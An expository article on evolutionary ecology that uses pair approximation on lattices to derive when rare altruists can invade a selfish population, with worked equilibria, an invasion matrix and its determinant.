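# When altruists can invade a selfish population on a lattice: conditions from pair approximation

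## The problem: why selfish players win when everyone mixes, and what local interaction changes

In evolutionary game theory, an individual's number of offspring depends on the behaviour of those it meets. One of the field's oldest problems is to explain altruism, a trait that reduces its bearer's number of offspring and increases that of others. If every individual meets every other equally often, selfish players outbreed altruists, however valuable the help. If individuals interact only with their neighbours and their offspring settle close by, altruists can sometimes spread from very small numbers. To find out when, theoretical ecologists use pair approximation, a method that tracks pairs of neighbouring sites on a lattice instead of single individuals.

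### Altruism as an effect on reproduction

This literature defines altruism by its effects, not its motives. *Competition for resources may reinforce the evolution of altruism* (van Baalen and Yamauchi, 2019) describes an altruist as an individual that lowers its own fitness and thereby raises the fitness of one or more others. Earlier writers often meant a specific act, such as dying to save a relative. *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I* (Hamilton, 1964) classifies behaviour by whether the actor gains or loses and whether its neighbours gain or lose. An altruist loses while its neighbours gain. Hamilton's selfish individual gains at its neighbours' expense, whereas the selfish player in the lattice models accepts help and gives none but does no direct harm.

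Stacey (2015), in *Multiscale Structure in Eco-Evolutionary Dynamics*, turns the definition into birth rates. Suppose an individual has z neighbours, of which n_A are altruists, and let b_0 be the birth rate of a selfish player without altruists nearby. Then

b_S = b_0 + B n_A/z for a selfish player, and

b_A = b_0 + B n_A/z − C for an altruist.

A player whose z neighbours are all altruists gains B, so each altruistic neighbour contributes B/z. Being an altruist has a cost C, even when the altruist has no neighbours to help. Altruists help altruistic and selfish neighbours alike.

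### Selfish players win in a mixed population

In a well-mixed population everyone draws its neighbours at random from the whole population. Altruists and selfish players then have the same expected share of altruists around them, namely p_A, the fraction of all sites that altruists hold. The help therefore cancels when one birth rate is subtracted from the other:

b_A − b_S = −C.

With b_0 = 1, B = 1 and C = 0.1, the birth rates are as follows.

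| Share of sites with altruists, p_A | Selfish player, b_S | Altruist, b_A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.91 |
| 0.40 | 1.40 | 1.30 |
| 0.80 | 1.80 | 1.70 |

Everyone breeds faster in the bottom row than in the top row, so altruism is good for the population. But in every row, the altruist's breeding rate is 0.1 lower than the selfish player's.

To turn birth rates into growth, suppose that an offspring needs an empty site and that both types die at the same rate d. If p_0 is the fraction of empty sites, altruists grow at b_A p_0 − d per head and selfish players at b_S p_0 − d. Let f be the share of altruists among all individuals. The general equation for a change in frequency, which Lion and Gandon (2009), in *Habitat saturation and the spatial evolutionary ecology of altruism*, also use as their starting point, multiplies f(1 − f) by the difference between the two growth rates. Here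 it gives

df/dt = −C p_0 f(1 − f).

The right-hand side is negative whenever both types are present and some sites are empty. With half of the sites empty, the ratio of altruists to selfish players shrinks at a rate of 0.05 and halves about every 14 units of time. Because a population with more help fills more of its habitat, a larger B may change p_0 and therefore the speed of the decline, but it cannot reverse the decline.

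The result is much the same when help lowers deaths instead of raising births. In van Baalen and Yamauchi's model, altruists lower their neighbours' death rate and raise their own from d_0 to d_0(1 + C). A selfish population at equilibrium neither grows nor shrinks, so a few altruists in it, meeting almost no other altruists, decline at the rate d_0 C. If there were more altruists, they would lower each other's death rate, but they would lower the selfish players' death rate just as much.

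### A rare type can be locally common

On a lattice, the population occupies a regular network in which each site has z neighbours. Each site holds an altruist (A) or a selfish player (S), or is empty (0). Parents place their offspring in adjacent empty sites. Barring mutation, an altruist's offspring are altruists, so altruists tend to have altruists next to them. Hamilton proposed the word "viscous" for populations whose members stay near their birthplace, and expected altruistic traits to be most common in the most viscous species. He called this only a rough qualitative indication, partly because his model assumed random mating, which is unlikely in such a population.

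Describing the clusters takes more than p_A. The standard quantities, which Lion (2016), in *Moment equations in spatial evolutionary ecology*, defines for large regular networks, are these:

- The global density p_a is the fraction of all sites in state a. The three global densities p_A, p_S and p_0 add up to 1.
- The pair density p_ab is the fraction of ordered neighbouring pairs with state a at one end and b at the other. Order does not affect the value, so p_AS = p_SA, and p_A = p_AA + p_AS + p_A0.
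- The local density q_{a|b} = p_ab/p_b is the chance that a random neighbour of a b site is in state a. For any given b, the three local densities add up to 1.
- The triplet version q_{a|bc} is the chance that a random neighbour of a b site is in state a, when another neighbour of that b site is already known to be in state c.

Below, p stands for p_A and q for q_{A|S}, the local density of altruists around selfish players. In a well-mixed population, every q_{a|b} equals p_a, so the assortment, q_{A|A} − q_{A|S}, is zero.

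A parent with room for an offspring has at least one empty neighbouring site, so at most z − 1 of its z neighbours can be helping it. This maximum fraction is φ = 1 − 1/z, or 3/4 on a square lattice with four neighbours per site. Stacey uses φ in this sense, but Lion writes φ for 1/z and φ̄ for 1 − 1/z, so a formula copied from one work into the other will be wrong unless the notation is converted.

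A small example shows how far local and global density can part. Take a square lattice of 100 by 100 sites whose opposite edges meet, so that every site has four neighbours. Place two altruists side by side, and let selfish players occupy about half of the other sites. Around the pair, three rows of four sites might read:

- selfish, empty, selfish, empty
- empty, altruist, altruist, selfish
- selfish, selfish, empty, empty

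Two adjacent altruists on a lattice of 10,000 sites give p_A = 0.0002. Each has one altruist among its four neighbours, so q_{A|A} = 1/4. The same value follows from the pair densities. Two of the lattice's 40,000 ordered pairs join an altruist to an altruist, so p_AA = 0.00005, and dividing by p_A gives 1/4. Of the roughly 5,000 selfish players, only three have an altruist neighbour, and each of those has just one, so q_{A|S} is about 0.00015. Many such pairs of altruists, far apart on a larger lattice, would give the same q_{A|A}, while square blocks of four would give 1/2.

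With B = 1 and C = 0.1 again, each altruist in the pair has a birth rate of 1 + 0.25 − 0.1 = 1.15, while the average selfish player has a birth rate of 1.00015. But the selfish players next to the pair have a higher birth rate than the altruists, 1.25, because they also get a quarter of the full benefit and don't lose the 0.1. A lone altruist has the lowest birth rate, 0.9, until it has an offspring next to it.

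Simulations of lattice models suggest that a favourable cluster is more than a passing accident. Stacey reports that the local densities around a rare type settle down even while its global density is still changing, so its typical neighbourhood stays the same as the cluster grows or shrinks. This makes it possible to give a rare type a single growth rate on a lattice.

van Baalen and Yamauchi ran one such simulation on a lattice of 200 by 200 sites with four neighbours each. Strong altruists, with a cost parameter of 0.08, appeared among weak altruists with a cost parameter of 0.01, and the benefit parameter was ten times the cost. The individuals could not move, but their clusters could, through births into neighbouring sites. The strong altruists spread. In the non-spatial equations for the same model they fell to the low level that recurrent mutation maintains. The model also includes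 competition for food, which diffuses across the lattice, so it is not a test of the birth rates above, but the reversal comes from space alone, since the rates are the same in both calculations.

### Help and competition fall on the same neighbours

Hamilton's rule holds that selection favours an altruistic trait if the benefit to the recipient, multiplied by the relatedness between recipient and altruist, exceeds the cost to the altruist. On a lattice, however, the neighbours an altruist helps also compete with it for space, which works against altruism.

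Hamilton measured relatedness by the expected fraction of a relative's genes that are identical by descent with the altruist's own. This fraction is one half for full siblings, one quarter for half-siblings and one eighth for cousins. By his rule, selection favours altruism if the gain to others divided by the loss to the altruist exceeds the inverse of relatedness. A sibling must therefore gain more than twice what the altruist loses, and a cousin more than eight times. Limited dispersal favours altruism to the extent that it keeps altruists among relatives, whom they can then help without having to recognise them.

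It also crowds them together, so a neighbour that breeds faster thanks to an altruist may fill the empty site where the altruist would have placed its own offspring. *Altruism in viscous populations* (Taylor, 1992) found that the two effects exactly balance in a population divided into patches, but *Altruism in viscous populations revisited* (Whitlock and Van Dyken, 2011) later disputed this result.

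On a lattice, an altruist's chance of finding room depends on q_{0|A}, the share of sites around altruists that are empty, rather than on p_0. Altruists therefore grow at b_A q_{0|A} − d per head and selfish players at b_S q_{0|S} − d, where the b's are now averages over each type. In the example of the pair, the altruists' higher birth rate of 1.15 gives them no advantage if they have less than about 87 per cent as many empty sites around them as selfish players have. Lion and Gandon expect such a shortfall, because individuals that help their neighbours to reproduce end up with fuller neighbourhoods, and they count it as an ecological cost of helping, on top of the physiological cost C. Whether altruists can invade depends on both densities, q_{A|A} and q_{0|A}, which are determined by births, deaths and movement on the lattice.

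### Invading and taking over

In lattice models, a type invades if it increases when rare. The invasion exponent λ is the long-run growth rate of a rare type in an established population, so the type invades if λ is positive. The calculation assumes the population is so large that chance does not affect the rare type's average growth.

In a finite population, a single altruist may die by chance before it breeds, even if altruists do well on average. The usual measure of a mutant's success is therefore its fixation probability, the chance that its descendants take over the population. A mutant with no effect on fitness takes over a population of N individuals with probability 1/N, so Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues (2004), in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, say that selection favours replacement by a mutant if its fixation probability exceeds 1/N,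 which is one per cent in a population of 100.

Exact fixation probabilities are unwieldy, and most general results assume weak selection. Fitness in these models is 1 − w + w × payoff, where w is the intensity of selection, and weak selection means w is close to zero. *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, 2006) justifies the assumption by noting that the game is only one of many factors that contribute to an individual's fitness.

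A type can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Nowak and colleagues give the example of tit-for-tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. In a large population of players who always defect, tit-for-tat does worse than they do while it is rare. Under weak selection, its fixation probability can still be above 1/N if it begins to outperform the defectors before it makes up a third of the population.

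Unconditional altruists in a mixed population fail both tests. Suppose an altruist gives another player a benefit b at a cost c to itself. The weak-selection condition of Nowak and colleagues for a fixation probability above 1/N then reduces to b + c(N − 1) < 0, which is impossible when b and c are positive. A larger benefit slightly lowers the altruists' fixation probability, because an altruist cannot receive help from itself and so has one fewer potential helper than a selfish player in the same population.

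### Where the method comes from

An exact equation for p_A on a lattice contains pair densities such as p_A0. The equations for pairs contain triplets, those for triplets contain groups of four, and so on without end. Pair approximation stops at pairs by assuming that q_{a|bc} ≈ q_{a|b}. Physicists had long used similar truncations in the kinetic theory of gases and liquids. In theoretical ecology, Stacey traces the method back at least to Matsuda, Ogita, Sasaki and Sato, who applied it to lattice populations in 1992. In *The Unit of Selection in Viscous Populations and the Evolution of Altruism*, van Baalen and Rand (1998) used it to derive explicit conditions under which a rare mutant invades, with altruism as their worked case. They noted that limited dispersal shields altruists from non-altruists but also hinders the export of altruism. Stacey restated their derivation step by step, in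 nearly the notation used here.

The work proceeds in this order:

1. Specify the model: the states of a site, the number of neighbours, and the rates of birth, death and migration for each type.
2. Close the equations for pairs by replacing each q_{a|bc} with q_{a|b}.
3. Find the equilibrium of a population that consists of selfish players and empty sites only.
4. Perturb that equilibrium with a few altruists and calculate λ, the rate at which their pair densities grow or shrink.
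5. Interpret the condition λ > 0 in terms of benefit, cost and assortment.
6. Check the prediction against simulations of the full lattice, because the closure in step 2 discards all structure larger than a pair.

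## Writing the model as pair equations and finding the all-selfish equilibrium

### Events and rates

An individual in the lattice model can die, reproduce or move. Altruists and selfish players differ only in their birth rates.

- Death: each individual dies at rate d, and its site becomes empty.
- Birth: each individual tries to reproduce at its birth rate, b_S or b_A. It picks one of its z neighbouring sites at random and places an offspring of its own type there if the site is empty. If the site is occupied, the attempt fails.
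- Migration: at rate m, each individual picks a neighbouring site at random and moves there if the site is empty.

Van Baalen and Rand used this life cycle in 1998, and Lion and Gandon later adopted it. They describe it as a variant of the contact process, a standard model in probability theory. In *Correlation Equations and Pair Approximations for Spatial Ecologies*, Rand (1999) calls the contact process the simplest mathematical model of an infection. An occupied site corresponds to an infected host, a birth to an infection, and a death to a recovery.

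A selfish player attempts to reproduce at rate b_0 + B n_A/z, and an altruist at rate b_0 + B n_A/z − C. An attempt succeeds only if it reaches an empty site. Take z = 4, b_0 = 2, B = 1 and C = 0.1, and suppose a parent's neighbours are two altruists, a selfish player and an empty site. A selfish parent makes 2.5 attempts per unit of time. One in four reaches the empty site, so it has 0.625 offspring per unit of time. An altruist in the same position makes 2.4 attempts and has 0.6 offspring. If the empty site fills, neither can reproduce, however much help it gets.

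The same restriction applies to the model in *The Adaptive Dynamics of Altruism in Spatially Heterogeneous Populations* (Le Galliard, Ferrière and Dieckmann, 2003). The paper assumes that an altruist improves all the sites around it equally, whoever lives there, for example by storing resources. The cost C does not depend on the number of neighbours because the altruist does this work even if all those sites are empty. In the paper's model, mobile individuals also have a lower birth rate, because the ability to move takes energy, whereas here migration does not affect the birth rate.

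Comparing formulas requires checking whether a rate refers to an individual or to a pair of sites. Rand's birth rate is the rate at which a parent fills one particular empty neighbour, which is b_0/z in the notation used here, so a value of 0.5 in Rand's equations corresponds to b_0 = 2 on a square lattice.

### The average help that a parent receives

The birth rates above depend on one individual's neighbours. Equations for the whole population require averaging these rates over only the individuals that have an empty neighbouring site for an offspring.

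Births of selfish players take place only across S0 pairs, in which a selfish player stands next to an empty site. Each of the parent's other z − 1 neighbours is an altruist with probability q_{A|S0}, so altruists make up a fraction φ q_{A|S0} of all its neighbours on average. The average birth rates are therefore

b_S = b_0 + Bφ q_{A|S0} and

b_A = b_0 + Bφ q_{A|A0} − C.

Leaving out φ would amount to counting a helper on the very site where the offspring is to go.

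Altruists need an existing selfish population to invade, so the rest of the calculation concerns a lattice that holds only selfish players and empty sites, where every birth rate is b_0.

### Counting players and pairs

All the equations follow from one rule, which Rand calls the master equation. The rate of change of any quantity is the sum, over all events, of each event's rate times the change it causes in that quantity.

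For the density of selfish players, the rule yields the growth rate per head already given for a lattice, with b_0 as the birth rate:

dp_S/dt = (b_0 q_{0|S} − d) p_S.

Migration does not appear in the equation because moving does not change the number of players, but it can change q_{0|S} by spreading them out. In a well-mixed population, q_{0|S} equals p_0, or 1 − p_S, and the equation becomes the logistic equation. The population then grows at rate b_0 − d while it is small and levels off at p_S = 1 − d/b_0. On a lattice, q_{0|S} is a separate unknown. It equals p_S0/p_S, so finding it requires an equation for the pair density p_S0.

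Three abbreviations keep that equation short. Stacey uses the same ones.

- β_S = b_0/z is the rate at which a selfish player fills one particular empty neighbour with an offspring.
- α_S = φ(b_0 + m) is the rate at which players would arrive at an empty site, by birth or migration, from its other z − 1 neighbours if all of these were selfish players.
- γ_{Sa} = d + φ m q_{0|Sa} is the rate at which a selfish player next to a site in state a vacates its own site, either by dying or by moving to one of its other neighbours.

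An ordered pair of neighbouring sites counts towards p_S0 if the first site holds a selfish player and the second is empty. Four kinds of change affect p_S0.

- 00 becomes S0. A player enters the first site from one of that site's other z − 1 neighbours. A fraction q_{S|00} of these neighbours are selfish players, so the gain is α_S q_{S|00} p_00.
- SS becomes S0. The player in the second site dies or moves away, which adds γ_SS p_SS.
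- S0 becomes 00. The player in the first site dies or moves to another neighbour, which removes γ_S0 p_S0.
- S0 becomes SS. The player in the first site may place an offspring in the second, at rate β_S, or a player may arrive there from one of the second site's other neighbours, at rate α_S q_{S|0S}. Together these remove (β_S + α_S q_{S|0S}) p_S0.

There is one more possibility, but it has no net effect. The player in the first site may move into the second, which turns S0 into 0S. Just as many pairs change from 0S to S0 in the same way. Adding up the four terms gives

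dp_S0/dt = α_S q_{S|00} p_00 + γ_SS p_SS − γ_S0 p_S0 − (β_S + α_S q_{S|0S}) p_S0.

The equation for pairs of selfish players contains two of the same terms with the opposite sign:

dp_SS/dt = 2(β_S + α_S q_{S|0S}) p_S0 − 2γ_SS p_SS.

The factors of 2 appear because pairs are ordered. An SS pair can arise from S0 or 0S, and either of its players can disappear. The density of empty pairs follows from the other two densities as p_00 = 1 − 2p_S0 − p_SS.

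### Each equation needs the next

The pair equations are exact so far, but they can't be solved on their own because they contain triplets. Both q_{S|00} and q_{S|0S} describe an empty site and two of its neighbours. If the players can move, q_{0|SS} and q_{0|S0} also appear.

Equations for triplets depend in turn on the frequencies of groups of four sites. For example, a row of three empty sites changes to S, 0, 0 when a selfish player enters the first site from a fourth site, so the rate of this change depends on how often a selfish player stands next to a row of three empty sites. On a finite lattice, this chain of equations ends only with a description of the entire lattice, and a lattice of 10,000 sites has 2^10,000 possible arrangements of selfish players and empty sites.

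If altruists are present, triplets already appear in the equation for the density of selfish players, because the average birth rate b_S contains q_{A|S0}, which depends on three sites.

All these equations describe averages over many runs of a random process. Lion justifies using them for a single population by assuming that the lattice is large, so that averaging over its many neighbourhoods has the same effect as averaging over many runs.

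### The closure and what it discards

The closure q_{a|bc} ≈ q_{a|b} assumes that, once a site's state is known, the state of one neighbour gives no further information about the others. The density of abc triplets is then p_ab p_bc/p_b, so every triplet density in the equations can be written in terms of pair and single-site densities.

Rand derives the assumption by treating the z neighbours of a b site as z independent draws, each of which produces an a with probability q_{a|b}. If one neighbour is already known, z − 1 draws remain, each with the same probability of producing an a. The expected number of a's among them is therefore (z − 1) q_{a|b}, which is φ times the expected number among all z. Rand writes κ for this factor and Q for z. The factor arises because the number of neighbours is fixed. For networks in which births and deaths create and destroy sites, Rand recommends a closure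 based on the Poisson distribution, in which the factor disappears.

With the closure, the equations no longer distinguish between arrangements with the same pair densities. Suppose selfish players occupy a tenth of a large square lattice, either in long straight rows or in long staircases that alternate one step right and one step up, with the rows or staircases far apart. In both cases every player has two selfish and two empty neighbours, so p_S, p_S0, p_SS and p_00 are the same.

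But an empty site next to a straight row touches only one player, so q_{S|0S} = 0. An empty site in the corner of a staircase touches two players, so one of its other three neighbours is a player and q_{S|0S} = 1/3. A birth into the corner therefore creates two SS pairs instead of one. Pair approximation replaces q_{S|0S} with q_{S|0}, which is 0.05/0.9, or about 0.056, for both arrangements.

The closure ignores loops, which let two neighbours of a site influence each other by a route that does not pass through the site itself. On a square lattice, for example, the sites above and to the right of a given site share another neighbour, diagonally opposite the given site, whose offspring can land in either. Lion notes that the closure therefore tends to work reasonably well on random networks but poorly on lattices, for which improved versions exist.

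With the closure in place, γ_SS and γ_S0 both become

γ_S = d + φ m q_{0|S},

and only two unknowns remain, p_S and p_S0. For z = 4, b_0 = 2, d = 1 and m = 0, for example, the equations reduce to

dp_S/dt = 2p_S0 − p_S and

dp_S0/dt = p_S − p_S0 − 3p_S0²/(1 − p_S).

### The all-selfish equilibrium

A population at equilibrium has as many births as deaths. If it is not extinct, the equation for p_S therefore gives

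q_{0|S} = d/b_0.

This holds with or without the closure, and on any lattice where each site has z neighbours. If players attempt to reproduce twice as often as they die, half of the sites around them must be empty.

The second condition is that the density of empty pairs no longer changes. Empty pairs disappear when a player enters one of the two sites, and they arise when the player in an S0 pair vacates its site. At equilibrium,

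α_S q_{S|00} p_00 = γ_S0 p_S0.

(Stacey prints q_{S|0S} on the left-hand side, but the derivation requires q_{S|00}.) The product q_{S|00} p_00 is the density of triplets with a player at one end and an empty site in the middle and at the other end. Starting from the S0 end of the same triplet, its density is also q_{0|0S} p_S0. Substituting this and dividing by p_S0 gives

q_{0|0S} = γ_S0/α_S.

Lion and Gandon reach this result, too, without an approximation. Only now is the closure needed. It replaces q_{0|0S} with q_{0|0} and γ_S0 with γ_S, so that

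q_{0|0} = γ_S/α_S.

Lion advises against closing the equations at the start of an analysis, and the advantage of waiting is clear here. Without migration, γ_S0 equals d, so q_{0|0S} = d/(φ b_0) is exact. The only approximation is using this value for the neighbours of all empty sites, including those with no player next to them.

The global density follows from counting S0 pairs from both ends. Seen from the players, p_S0 = q_{0|S} p_S, and seen from the empty sites, p_S0 = q_{S|0}(1 − p_S). Setting these equal gives

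p_S = q_{S|0}/(q_{S|0} + q_{0|S}), where q_{S|0} = 1 − q_{0|0}.

With z = 4, b_0 = 2, d = 1 and m = 0, the steps are as follows.

1. φ = 3/4, so α_S = 1.5, and γ_S = 1.
2. q_{0|S} = 1/2.
3. q_{0|0} = 1/1.5 = 2/3, and so q_{S|0} = 1/3.
4. p_S = (1/3)/(1/3 + 1/2) = 0.4.

Rand's formula for the same density also gives 0.4 if we convert the birth rate and correct a reversed sign in the printed version. The next table compares this density with that of a well-mixed population that has the same birth and death rates.

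| Quantity at equilibrium | Well mixed | Pair approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Sites with selfish players | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Empty share of a player's neighbours | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Empty share of an empty site's neighbours | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Ordered pairs with a player, then an empty site | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Ordered pairs of two players | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Ordered pairs of two empty sites | 0.25 | 0.40 |

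The values in the last column can be checked by computing the four terms in the equation for p_S0. The gains are 1.5 × 1/3 × 0.4 = 0.2 from empty pairs and 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 from SS pairs. The losses are 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 from sites being vacated and (0.5 + 1.5 × 1/3) × 0.2 = 0.2 from sites being filled, so they cancel the gains.

Selfish players have the same number of empty neighbours in both columns, because births must balance deaths. On the lattice, offspring settle next to their parents, so the players form clumps with larger gaps between them. The population must therefore be sparser for each player to have the same number of empty neighbours.

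If players start scattered at random over half of the lattice's sites, births and deaths balance at first because q_{0|S} = 1/2. But with p_S = 0.5 and p_S0 = 0.25, the reduced equation for p_S0 gives 0.5 − 0.25 − 0.375 = −0.125, so S0 pairs become rarer as the players cluster. Players then have fewer empty sites next to them, and deaths begin to exceed births. The density falls until it settles at 0.4.

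Without migration, the formula for the density simplifies to

p_S = (φ b_0 − d)/(φ b_0 − d/z).

Clumping matters most when the population is barely able to replace itself. For z = 4 and d = 1, the densities are these:

| Birth rate, b_0 | Well mixed | Pair approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.20 | extinct |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Migration breaks up the clumps and moves the result towards the well-mixed one. With b_0 = 2 and d = 1 as before, a migration rate of 2 raises γ_S to 1.75 and α_S to 3, which gives q_{0|0} = 0.58 and p_S = 0.45. A migration rate of 18 brings p_S to 0.49. q_{0|S} stays at 1/2 throughout, because moving neither creates nor removes players.

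### When the selfish population can persist

In the first row of the last table, the well-mixed population survives and the lattice population does not. The population can persist only if some of the sites around empty sites are occupied, that is, if q_{S|0} is positive. This requires γ_S < α_S. Without migration the condition is d < φ b_0, or

b_0/d > z/(z − 1).

In a well-mixed population, b_0 only has to exceed d. On a lattice without migration, it must exceed d by more than a third with four neighbours per site (a square lattice), and by more than a fifth with six. The threshold is higher because even a very sparse population on a lattice is crowded locally. At the threshold, q_{0|S} = d/b_0 = φ, so the average player has one occupied neighbour out of z. Attempts to reproduce into that site fail, so the birth rate must be higher to compensate.

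Lion and Gandon also give the condition with migration. If w = m/b_0 is the migration rate relative to the birth rate, then inserting q_{0|S} = d/b_0 into γ_S < α_S and rearranging gives

b_0/d > (1 + φw)/(φ(1 + w)).

For w = 0, this is the previous condition. On a square lattice, the threshold falls from 1.33 to 1.17 if players try to move as often as they try to reproduce (w = 1), and to 1.03 if they try to move nine times as often. As migration becomes very high, the threshold approaches 1, the value for a well-mixed population.

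These thresholds are too low. Lion and Gandon describe the pair approximation's value as a lower bound on the critical ratio of births to deaths. Rand reports that for the contact process, in which individuals do not move, both the well-mixed equation and pair approximation underestimate the critical rate, though pair approximation comes closer. Near the threshold, the states of distant sites become correlated, and pair approximation misses this because it follows only neighbouring pairs. A selfish population on a square lattice may therefore still die out at a ratio slightly above 4/3. The ratio of 2 in the worked example is further above the threshold. Lion and Gandon used this ratio, among others, to simulate invasions by altruists on random networks of 900 sites with four neighbours each.

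## Testing whether rare altruists grow: linear stability and the benefit-to-cost condition

Suppose a few altruists appear in a selfish population at equilibrium. While they are rare, they hardly affect the selfish players, so q_{S|0} and q_{0|0}, which describe the surroundings of empty sites, keep their equilibrium values. Whether the altruists spread then depends on three pair densities, p_A0, p_AS and p_AA, which add up to p_A. If all three grow together, the altruists invade.

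### Pairs that contain an altruist

The abbreviations for the selfish population now need a version for each type. For i = A or S,

α_i = φ(b_i + m), β_i = b_i/z and γ_i = d_i + φ m q_{0|i}.

As before, α_i measures arrivals at an empty site, β_i measures births into one particular empty neighbour, and γ_i measures how fast a player vacates its site. The death rates have a subscript because the general result also holds when they differ.

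Six kinds of change affect p_A0:

- 00 becomes A0. An altruist next to the first site enters it, by birth or migration. This requires a triplet of an altruist and two empty sites, so the gain is α_A q_{0|0A} p_A0.
- AS becomes A0. The selfish player dies or moves away, which adds γ_S p_AS.
- AA becomes A0. The altruist in the second site dies or moves away, which adds γ_A p_AA.
- A0 becomes 00. The altruist dies or moves to another neighbour, which removes γ_A p_A0.
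- A0 becomes AA. The altruist places an offspring in the empty site, or another altruist arrives there, which removes (β_A + α_A q_{A|0A}) p_A0.
- A0 becomes AS. A selfish player arrives in the empty site, which removes α_S q_{S|0A} p_A0.

An AS pair forms when an empty site is next to both an altruist and a selfish player, and either of them fills it. The gain is (α_A + α_S) q_{S|0A} p_A0. The pair disappears when either player leaves or dies, at rate γ_A + γ_S. The equation for AA pairs has the same form as that for SS pairs in the selfish population, with gains of 2(β_A + α_A q_{A|0A}) p_A0 and losses of 2γ_A p_AA.

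The γ's in this list already use the closure. The closure also replaces q_{S|0A} with q_{S|0}, and q_{0|0A} with q_{0|0}, which equals 1 − q_{S|0} because altruists are rare. It replaces q_{A|0A} with q_{A|0}, which is practically zero because most empty sites have no altruist next to them. This last replacement is the most questionable, because an empty site next to one altruist is more likely than most to be next to another.

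With σ = (α_A + α_S) q_{S|0}, the equations are linear in the three pair densities, with these coefficients:

| Rate of change of | Multiplying p_A0 | Multiplying p_AS | Multiplying p_AA |
|---|---|---|---|
| p_A0 | α_A − β_A − γ_A − σ | γ_S | γ_A |
| p_AS | σ | −(γ_A + γ_S) | 0 |
| p_AA | 2β_A | 0 | −2γ_A |

This is the invasion matrix, M. Its first entry is α_A − β_A − γ_A − (α_A + α_S) q_{S|0}. Stacey prints the simplified matrix without the term −γ_A, but that term appears in the version before the closure and is needed for the determinant.

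A mutant that is identical to the selfish players provides a check, since it should neither grow nor shrink on average. For z = 4, b_0 = 2, d = 1 and m = 0, the selfish equilibrium has q_{S|0} = 1/3. Both α's are then 1.5, both γ's are 1, β_A is 0.5 and σ is 1, so the rows of the matrix are

- −1, 1, 1
- 1, −2, 0
- 1, 0, −2.

Each eigenvalue of the matrix is the growth rate of a mixture of pairs whose proportions stay fixed, and the corresponding eigenvector gives those proportions. The eigenvalues here are 0, −2 and −3. The leading (largest) eigenvalue is zero, as it should be when the mutant is identical to the residents, and its eigenvector contains A0, AS and AA pairs in the proportions 2 : 1 : 1. Without the −γ_A term, the first entry of the matrix would be 0 and the leading eigenvalue would be 0.73, so the mutant would invade a population of its own kind.

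### Why the matrix depends on the altruists' neighbourhoods

In an ordinary stability analysis, the matrix consists of fixed numbers. One evaluates it at the equilibrium, where the rare type is absent, and every term that contains the rare type's density drops out. That does not work here, because under the closure the altruists' birth rate is

b_A = b_0 + Bφ q_{A|A} − C,

and q_{A|A} does not vanish with p_A. It equals p_AA/p_A, a ratio of two small numbers. If half of the clusters on a large lattice disappeared, p_AA and p_A would both fall by half, and the remaining altruists would have the same company as before. At p_A = 0 the ratio is undefined, so the equilibrium itself doesn't supply a value for it.

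The missing value comes from the altruists' own dynamics. Let v stand for the three local densities around altruists, q_{0|A}, q_{S|A} and q_{A|A}. These are the three pair densities divided by p_A. Lion shows that they obey

dv/dt = Mv − λ(t)v,

where λ(t) is the altruists' growth rate per head at time t. The equation contains v but not p_A, so an average altruist's neighbourhood develops in the same way whether there are a hundred altruists or a million, provided that they are still rare. It stops changing when Mv = λv, that is, when v is an eigenvector of M. Since M itself contains q_{A|A}, the two must agree: the value put into the matrix has to come back out of its leading eigenvector.

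Ferrière and Le Galliard (2001), in *Invasion Fitness and Adaptive Dynamics in Spatial Population Models*, compare this calculation to finding the growth rate of an age-structured population from its table of births and deaths. In both cases the growth rate is the leading eigenvalue of a matrix, but the entries of the spatial matrix depend on the local structure of the population. *Stochastic spatial models of plant diseases* follows the same steps to study the evolution of resistance: calculate the resident densities, find the local structure around the rare type, insert both into the invasion equations as fixed numbers, and find the leading eigenvalue.

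A single growth rate would mean little unless the local densities settled much faster than the altruists' numbers changed. For the identical mutant, departures from the leading mixture shrink at rates of 2 and 3 per unit of time, while its global density stays constant. With d = 1, a unit of time is an average lifetime, so little of these departures remains after two lifetimes. A slightly better or worse type has a leading eigenvalue close to zero, and its other two eigenvalues are nearly the same as the identical mutant's, so its local densities settle long before its global density has changed much. According to Lion, either weak selection or the rarity of the mutant is enough to justify treating the local densities as settled.

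Before that, the growth rate can have the wrong sign. In the same population with B = 1 and C = 0.1, consider single altruists scattered so that half of each one's neighbours are empty and half are selfish. With no altruists nearby, each has a birth rate of 1.9, and half of its attempts to reproduce succeed. The rate of successful births is therefore 0.95, below the death rate of 1, so the altruists at first decline at a rate of 0.05, exactly as in a well-mixed population with half of its sites empty. But their offspring settle next to them, which raises q_{A|A}. According to the pair equations, the altruists begin to increase after a little more than a third of an average lifetime.

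*Altruism can proliferate through group/kin selection despite high random gene flow* (2012) makes the same point about a population divided into groups. The share of altruists need not rise steadily, and its current direction of change is the right test of invasion only after the composition of the groups has settled. Simulations that test for invasion should therefore discard the first few lifetimes.

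### The sign of the determinant

Finding the threshold for invasion does not require solving for λ. The determinant of a matrix is the product of its eigenvalues, so it is zero whenever one of them is zero. For the invasion matrix,

det M = 2γ_A[(α_A − γ_A)(γ_A + γ_S) − (α_A + α_S)γ_A q_{S|0}].

The terms with β_A cancel. The selfish equilibrium supplies q_{S|0} = 1 − γ_S/α_S, and inserting this value turns the determinant into a product:

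det M = (2γ_A/α_S)(α_S + γ_A)(α_A γ_S − α_S γ_A).

Only the last factor can be negative or zero, so it decides the sign.

A positive determinant means that the altruists grow, but this takes some showing. A stable 3 × 3 matrix has a negative determinant, because the product of three negative numbers is negative, so a positive determinant rules out stability. A negative determinant is ambiguous in general, since two positive eigenvalues and a negative one also have a negative product. The form of this particular matrix excludes that case. For a mixture that grows at rate λ, the second and third rows give

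p_AS = σ p_A0/(λ + γ_A + γ_S) and p_AA = 2β_A p_A0/(λ + 2γ_A).

Inserting these into the first row and dividing by p_A0 leaves one equation for λ:

λ = α_A − β_A − γ_A − σ + γ_S σ/(λ + γ_A + γ_S) + 2β_A γ_A/(λ + 2γ_A).

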